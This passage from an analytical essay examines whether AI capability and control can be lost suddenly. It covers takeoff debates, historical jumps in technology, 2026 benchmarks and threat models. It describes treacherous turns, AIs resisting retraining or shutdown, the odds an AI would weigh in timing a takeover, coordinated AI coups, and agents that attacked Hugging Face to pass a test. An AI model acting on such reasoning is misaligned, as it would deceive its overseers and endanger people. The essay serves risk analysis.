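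The second claim depends on researchers not missing important ideas for long. Ngo points out that the field largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. Researchers also don't design a modern AI's abilities directly. They choose what to train it for, and its abilities develop during training. If they train it on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other skills follow, an important skill might appear as a side effect, much as happened in evolution.

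Ngo also considered how new insights interact with hardware. If an insight makes existing hardware more productive and has a larger effect when there is more hardware, finding it later could cause a bigger jump. A laboratory that found it early could try it on a hundred machines, while one that found it ten years later might have a million because investors had paid for more machines in the meantime. If hardware can instead substitute for insight, steady growth in compute smooths out the effect of irregular discoveries. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from the second situation towards the first. If he is right, voluntary provision could make a jump bigger, even while the competition it funds makes one less likely.

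Ngo called Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That seems fair. Christiano gives good reasons why the human case may not carry over to AI, but anyone who accepts them still needs separate evidence that AI will improve smoothly.

### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in an online chat and then argued about it with him directly. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even a tenth of the effect. For example, nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added fairly little to existing techniques but played far better than earlier programs.

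Yudkowsky also thought economic output, which Christiano's test relied on, was a poor measure of AI capability. A faster way to design vaccines adds little to the economy if trials and approvals take up most of the time, and a self-driving car can't earn money until governments allow it on the road. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore such obstacles. Slow adoption could hide a smooth rise in ability as well as a sudden one, so this objection is stronger against the test than against the claim that AI improves gradually.

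Christiano answered that large jumps are easier in fields where people have spent little money. DeepMind, for example, put a large team on a problem that much smaller groups had worked on before. He thought AGI would arrive only after an industry had spent enormous sums looking for every advantage, leaving fewer easy gains. He expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually, making programming much faster well before AI became overwhelming.

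Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction to bet on, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone could measure AI progress at all. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing a given task needs each year. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but wasn't convinced it had much to do with anything important.

Some later developments fit Christiano's account better, because coding assistants improved over several years and the industry was already spending enormous sums by 2026. But world output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years. Yudkowsky expected this, but it also fits the early years of steady growth in the tripling example, when AI's share of the economy is still tiny.

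### Jumps in older technologies

Each debater could find inventions that suited their side, so the research group AI Impacts searched more systematically. It collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, found historical figures for related measures, and compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, so it would have come 95 years early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) gives these counts.

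| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of ten years or more | 20 |
| Trends with a clear jump of a hundred years or more | 12 |
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Jumps of a hundred years or more | 39 |
| Clear jumps of a hundred years or more | 14 |

The researchers called a jump "clear" if, in their judgment, the earlier trend was regular enough for the new record to lie well outside it. The 14 clear, large jumps came from ten events, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. The gain in energy released per unit of weight from nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

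*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports large, clear jumps in roughly a third of the trends AI Impacts studied. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is a rough upper limit on how often similar technologies have one. Such jumps are evidently not very rare, but they accounted for only about 14% of all progress in the average trend.

Whether an advance counted as a jump depended heavily on what was measured. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an extraordinary advance for a short message, but a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for other measures. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, yet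 it was a poor weapon. These findings give some support to Christiano's view that jumps are rarer in whatever people are really trying to improve, although Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, the strength of chess programs and accuracy at labelling images, had a jump of ten years or more. The image trend includes the 2012 contest won by a neural network called AlexNet. But two trends are a small sample, and the image contest had only two years of results before AlexNet. Ten years is also a high bar for AI. A system five years ahead of its trend would not have counted, though it would be a major surprise in 2026.

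### How steady progress can look sudden

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was one of the ten events. Aeroplanes had been flying further for years and getting faster in small steps, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

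Long tasks can produce a similar effect in AI. Suppose an agent attempts a task with 50 steps, and a single mistake ends the attempt. If each step is equally hard and the steps don't affect one another, the agent's chance of finishing is its reliability per step raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability per step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.5% |
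| 95% | 18 | 8% |
| 99% | 39 | 60% |

The agent completes roughly twice as many steps each time, but it finishes almost no tasks at first, then a few, and then most of them.

A small addition to the agent could have the same effect suddenly. If the agent that is 90% reliable learns to notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, only one step in a hundred fails twice. The agent's chance of finishing the task then rises from 0.5% to 60%. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by a missing ingredient. But developers who had been counting steps would already have known that mistakes were causing the agent to fail nearly every task, and would have had a strong reason to look for such a fix, as Christiano expects.

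*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used a simulated attack on a computer network in 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that completed each one 90%, 95% or 99% of the time would finish the whole attack about 3%, 19% or 72% of the time. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others, and a model may get stuck at the same one every time. The number of steps completed should still give earlier warning of rising capability than the number of finished attacks.

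Ngo notes that people can supply the abilities an AI lacks, so its economic value should rise fairly smoothly. A firm will pay for an agent that completes 39 of a task's 50 steps if an employee can do the rest. An AI working against its operators would usually have nobody to finish the job, so its ability to carry out a long plan alone could become important much more abruptly than its commercial value rises.

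### A steady index and an abrupt benchmark

In 2026, AI progress looked steady on one kind of measure and sudden on another. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Less than six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

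The index is better evidence about AI's general level, because no single test has much influence on it. Its steady rise counts against a recent jump in overall ability, but averaging over many tests can hide a jump in one skill. If models suddenly became excellent at AI research but improved at the usual rate in everything else, the index might rise only slightly faster than usual. The index also provides little evidence about unreleased models.

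ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can go from failing almost completely at a type of problem to solving much of it within half a year. It doesn't show that the underlying ability jumped, because the benchmark began in March and there is no earlier trend to compare the rise with. The rise couldn't be classed as a clear jump by AI Impacts' method. There was also an intermediate result in July, when Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%.

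The rise looks much smoother if each score is treated as a chance of success and converted to odds, by dividing it by the chance of failure. The odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 3 to 7 in late July and 5 to 3 in early September. They doubled more than six times in the first four months and about twice in the next six weeks, or roughly one and a half times a month in both periods. Three scores from different companies' models are far too few to establish a trend. The calculation also shows a problem with the gradual view, because someone who can choose the scale after seeing the scores can make almost any rise look smooth. For a fair test, both the measure and the forecast would have to be fixed in advance.

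Part of the score comes from the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% on a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The score rose 37 points without any change to the model, which is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a direct measure of a model's ability. It is also a reason for caution about forecasts of smooth progress, because developers can change this software much faster than they can train a new model.

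A change in the rate of progress may be a better warning of a jump than any single score. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 historical trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and the trends were chosen for their jumps. If the pattern holds for AI, the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic is a mild reason to expect a jump.

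## Whether gradual provision can end in a sudden loss of control

Even if AI capabilities never jumped and people gave AI resources a little at a time, they could still lose control of it in a day. The first three premises of the argument for gradual provision cover how an AI gets its resources, not what it does once it has them.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI spreads gradually through cars, factories and armies. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone kills civilians, and people argue about regulation. But accidents become rarer as the systems improve, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out.

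Gradual provision may end in what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, attributes this change to the AI's incentives. An AI does best by trading with others until it reaches a level of ability at which it can take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down.

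Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a month from zero, and the AI cooperates until the chance reaches 90%. Its operators see seven and a half years of good behaviour. When it attacks, it is hardly more capable than it was a month earlier, so its operators would get no warning from its test scores. People may also have kept giving it resources because it behaved well, and those resources raised its chance of success. The weak conclusion still holds, because the AI needed no hidden leap in ability, but the loss of control is abrupt.

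A sudden loss of control does not require the AI to have planned it from the start. In one of Bostrom's variants, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it answers questions helpfully and earns money, because it has no better method. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. A test for hidden plans would have found none in the early years, because the AI had not yet formed one.

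In another variant, an AI expects its programmers to replace it with one that has similar goals, so it doesn't mind if they shut it down. It might even malfunction in a way that gives the programmers a false insight and makes them trust the next system more.

A treacherous turn requires an AI that can judge its chances of success without rehearsing the takeover. If it is overconfident, it will act too soon and people may catch it, as Carlsmith expects of weak systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait until they were strong enough to get away with it, so even weak systems don't always behave well. But they only wanted a passing score, so they had little reason to wait.

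### Why an AI might act early

An AI with no rivals could wait until it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination. Sotala points out that waiting becomes risky if another AI might act first.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking power if it acts now. Acting later would have a 40% chance of success, but the AI has only a 20% chance of still being able to act by then, because a rival will probably have taken over. Waiting therefore gives it an 8% chance overall (20% of 40%), so it does better to act now, although it will probably fail. Waiting would be better only if its chance of still being able to act were above 25%. An AI whose developers are about to retrain it could face the same choice without any rival.

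The example assumes that an AI gets nothing if it misses its chance. Suppose instead that people promise it something worth 5% as much as taking power, provided it never attacks. Waiting is then worth 12%, because the AI has an 80% chance of having to settle for the promise. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could work like this. But people can keep such a promise only while they are in charge, so it protects them much better against an AI that fears retraining than against one that fears a rival AI.

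An AI that acts early might fail to take over the world and still kill a great many people. Sotala therefore defines a lower bar, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. The AI might only be trying to become independent enough to defend itself against stronger AIs, not to rule.

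The AI would not have to be superintelligent at everything either. Sotala suggests that skill in biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation might be enough, depending on how good the world's defences are. He also notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal. An owner may therefore make an AI dangerous by giving it authority, even if its intelligence stays the same.

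People can voluntarily provide resources to many strong AIs at once. If these AIs compete closely, as Hanson expects, it would be harder for one of them to dominate, but each would also have a reason to act before it was ready. Premature attempts would fail more often and would warn people, but they might also kill millions. Sotala adds that such a disaster could disrupt institutions and long-term planning, which would make it harder to contain the next AI.

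### How large a share of the world's resources is enough

A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) suggests that an AI with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably win by military force alone, without any untested method of persuasion. This is an upper limit, because the commenter expects people to lose the ability to stop the AI some time before it reaches that point.

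AI companies are very far from this limit. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly a thousandth of world output a year. If that revenue tripled every year, it would still take more than five years to reach half of world output. People would see it coming, and the revenue belongs to the companies rather than their AIs. But output is a crude measure of power. A company could do much of the most important AI research while producing a tiny share of the world's goods and services.

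History suggests that a much smaller share can be enough to start with. In 1920 Adolf Hitler was a speaker for a small party in Munich, and twenty years later his armies occupied much of Europe. He took over a state that other people had built, so he did not have to outproduce Germany to control it.

Suppose a parliament has 100 members, the governing party has 51 of them, and the party votes as its majority decides. Anyone who controls 26 of the party's members controls the parliament. An AI that those 26 relied on for advice could have the same influence. However, this works only while the other 25 keep voting with the majority, and they may leave the party once they realise who is making the decisions.

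The German case is also less alarming than the starting point suggests. Most small parties stay small, and Hitler's had won about a third of the vote in open elections by the time conservatives who thought they could control him helped to make him chancellor. A coalition of other states eventually defeated him, so he had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. History therefore gives much more support to the claim that a small group can capture a state than to the claim that it can capture the world.

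Kokotajlo has this kind of capture in mind. He imagines AIs taking over the company that built or bought them, and the company then taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than through war.

### Kokotajlo's argument about leads

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that, since industrialisation began, a 30-year lead had been enough to conquer the rest of the world. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be between about 4 months and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he thought a company might keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

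In his review, Kokotajlo says this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world finds 40 important ideas a year, so a 30-year lead is worth 1,200 ideas. One company is 120 ideas, or three years, ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, rivals can find 120 ideas in less than four months. The company's lead in time has shrunk, and it still needs 1,080 more secret ideas to gain a decisive advantage.

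How long this takes depends on the company's share of the world's research. The table assumes that the company keeps all its new ideas secret, and that its rivals publish theirs and never rediscover the company's.

| Company's share of world research | Research 10 times as fast | Research 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 years | 27 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |

Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. The example supports him only at the higher speed, and even then the result depends heavily on how quickly rivals rediscover the company's secrets. If they rediscovered every secret after six months, the company would never have many more than 600 secrets and would never reach 1,200. He expects leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research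 does, which would help the company, but he isn't sure it would help enough.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities. That gap can become decisive without a sudden jump if the leader keeps pulling ahead. Steady investment in one very large company could therefore produce a sudden change in the balance of power, but spreading the same investment over many companies would make such a change less likely.

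### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

A large lead would still have to be turned into power over the physical world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists six conditions that would together be sufficient for a fast catastrophe, meaning one that happens within minutes to a couple of weeks. In these conditions, knowledge means what an AI can use without doing new experiments or breaking into anything, and control means the actions its permissions, tools and access allow. The right-hand column of the table applies the conditions to voluntary provision.

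| Condition | Effect of voluntary provision |
|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligent AI exists | Helps to pay for it |
| 2. The AI either has the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it | Can supply the knowledge in advance |
| 3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly | Can make this step unnecessary |
| 4. It quickly turns knowledge into enough control for a catastrophe | Can supply the control in advance |
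| 5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe | No direct effect |
| 6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm | May weaken this, if cooperation pays better |

A long list of conditions for a fast catastrophe is reassuring only if people haven't already met some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that condition 5 is certain and that each of the other four (superintelligence, knowledge, control and fast misuse) has a 50% chance of being met. The chance of a fast catastrophe is then about 6%. If people have already provided the knowledge and control voluntarily over several years, only two uncertain conditions remain and the chance is 25%.

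Luuk's main argument, which concerns condition 3, is that an AI needing new physical knowledge must do experiments, and these take time however clever the AI is. In his simulation, an AI searches for useful hypotheses and tests them one at a time. Even an AI that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in a physical laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests ran at digital speed.

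The simulation also limits how much intelligence can help. An ordinary agent picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while a superintelligent one picks it 90% of the time, so it can never be more than nine times as fast. This limit comes from how the simulation defines intelligence. A much smarter scientist might think of a hypothesis that wasn't on the list, or design one experiment that replaced ten. Luuk says the simulation isn't an empirical model of real AI systems. The point about slow experiments is more robust, because greater intelligence can't shorten a two-year drug trial to a week.

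Gradual provision gives an AI time that a fast takeoff would not. Suppose a catastrophe would require ten years of laboratory results. An AI starting from nothing could not get them in two weeks, but a drug company's AI might direct the same experiments for ten years, with the company's customers paying for them. If it then turned against people, it would already have the results it needed.

Control matters even more in Luuk's scheme. He scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1, and describes competence as IKC + KC + C. If I and K are both 0.5, doubling intelligence raises competence by only 14%, while doubling control doubles competence. He calls the formula an accounting device, so the exact figures mean little. But it reflects a sensible idea, that an AI with a lot of authority can do harm without much intelligence.

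Luuk recommends keeping approvals that no single person or AI can bypass. In the simulation's digital setting, adding ten steps that required authorisation cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Owners who give an AI resources but keep such approvals would make condition 4 harder to meet, though Luuk accepts that commercial pressure works against keeping them. He also advises developers to limit AI to giving advice by default, but this would not help much if people always followed the advice.

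The conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary, so preventing one of them doesn't rule out other routes. Luuk names slower routes, and accidents in which nobody intends harm. He also makes an exception for purely digital attacks, where tests are quick and there may be no physical barrier.

### Losing control slowly, then abruptly

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a world in which people lose control slowly and may then suddenly lose what remains. He thinks this is more likely than a single AI taking its creators by surprise.

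The slow part begins because AI is better at goals that are easy to measure. Reported crime is easier to reduce than actual crime, and an automated police force might reduce it by suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. At first people correct such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for that, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

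*The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* corrects a common misreading of part I. The systems are capable agents rather than simple tools, and they cause harm without needing a secret plan. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds a reason people would lose their understanding of the world. People now often have to know a field quite well before they can use AI in it, but AI may take over that work too.

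In Christiano's account, the abrupt loss of control involves AIs that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps the systems that score well, and an AI that wants influence has a reason to score well. Christiano thinks such AIs could plausibly arise by default, since many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence. But training changes successful systems in small steps, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any AI is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending. He doesn't know how often influence-seeking systems would appear, and whether a treacherous turn happens depends on much the same question.

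People would be more willing to give resources to influence-seeking AIs because those AIs would be useful. If people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of these systems, a war or a cyberattack might trigger one. Some systems would stop doing their jobs, and the disruption would give others less reason to keep cooperating. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Kokotajlo thinks the phrase is a euphemism, and imagines powerful AIs deciding together to launch a coup. By 2021 he considered a version of this scenario the most plausible route to disaster.

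People can gradually lose the ability to recover from a general failure of the machines they depend on. Suppose they can run 60% of essential services by hand, lose five percentage points of this ability every year, and need at least 30% to survive while they repair the machines. A general failure after five years would cause a terrible few months, but they could recover because they could still run 35% of services. Two years later they could run only 25%, too little to survive until the machines were repaired, even though their ability had declined at the same steady rate throughout.

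Christiano acknowledges that people could deliberately keep more of these skills, but he thinks a large effort to reduce dependence on AI might be very expensive. He also expects warnings to be patchy. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for that effort. I find this less convincing for essential services, because a government could test a backup by switching off the AI for a day without waiting for an accident.

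There might be no visible disaster. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They try to respond, but the response depends on the same systems.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that a collapse doesn't require AIs that seek influence. Smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, could together weaken institutions until a modest shock started a chain of failures. This is plausible because institutions rely on one another, and it gives a reason to expect a critical threshold. But the paper leaves open where that threshold lies, and therefore how close society is to it.

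Loss of control can also be gradual throughout. Kulveit and colleagues trace this idea to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described human potential or values eroding over a long time. He thought near-term choices might still determine whether this happened, so even a slow loss could become impossible to prevent early on.

Provision can be sudden too. A government losing a war might hand its arms factories and supply lines to an AI within a week, then keep the arrangement after the war until nobody else could run them. A laboratory might release a new AI and give it a whole data centre in an afternoon. The table below excludes the classic takeover, in which an AI escapes and secretly gathers what it needs, because nobody provides the resources.

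| | Gradual loss of control | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual provision | Firms and states come to depend on AI, and people lose their influence over decades, as Kulveit and colleagues describe | AIs spread through the economy by being useful, then fail or defect together during a war, as in *What failure looks like* |
| Sudden provision | A government hands its war industry to an AI in a week, and over twenty years loses the people who could run it | A laboratory gives a new AI a data centre in an afternoon, and the AI strikes within days |
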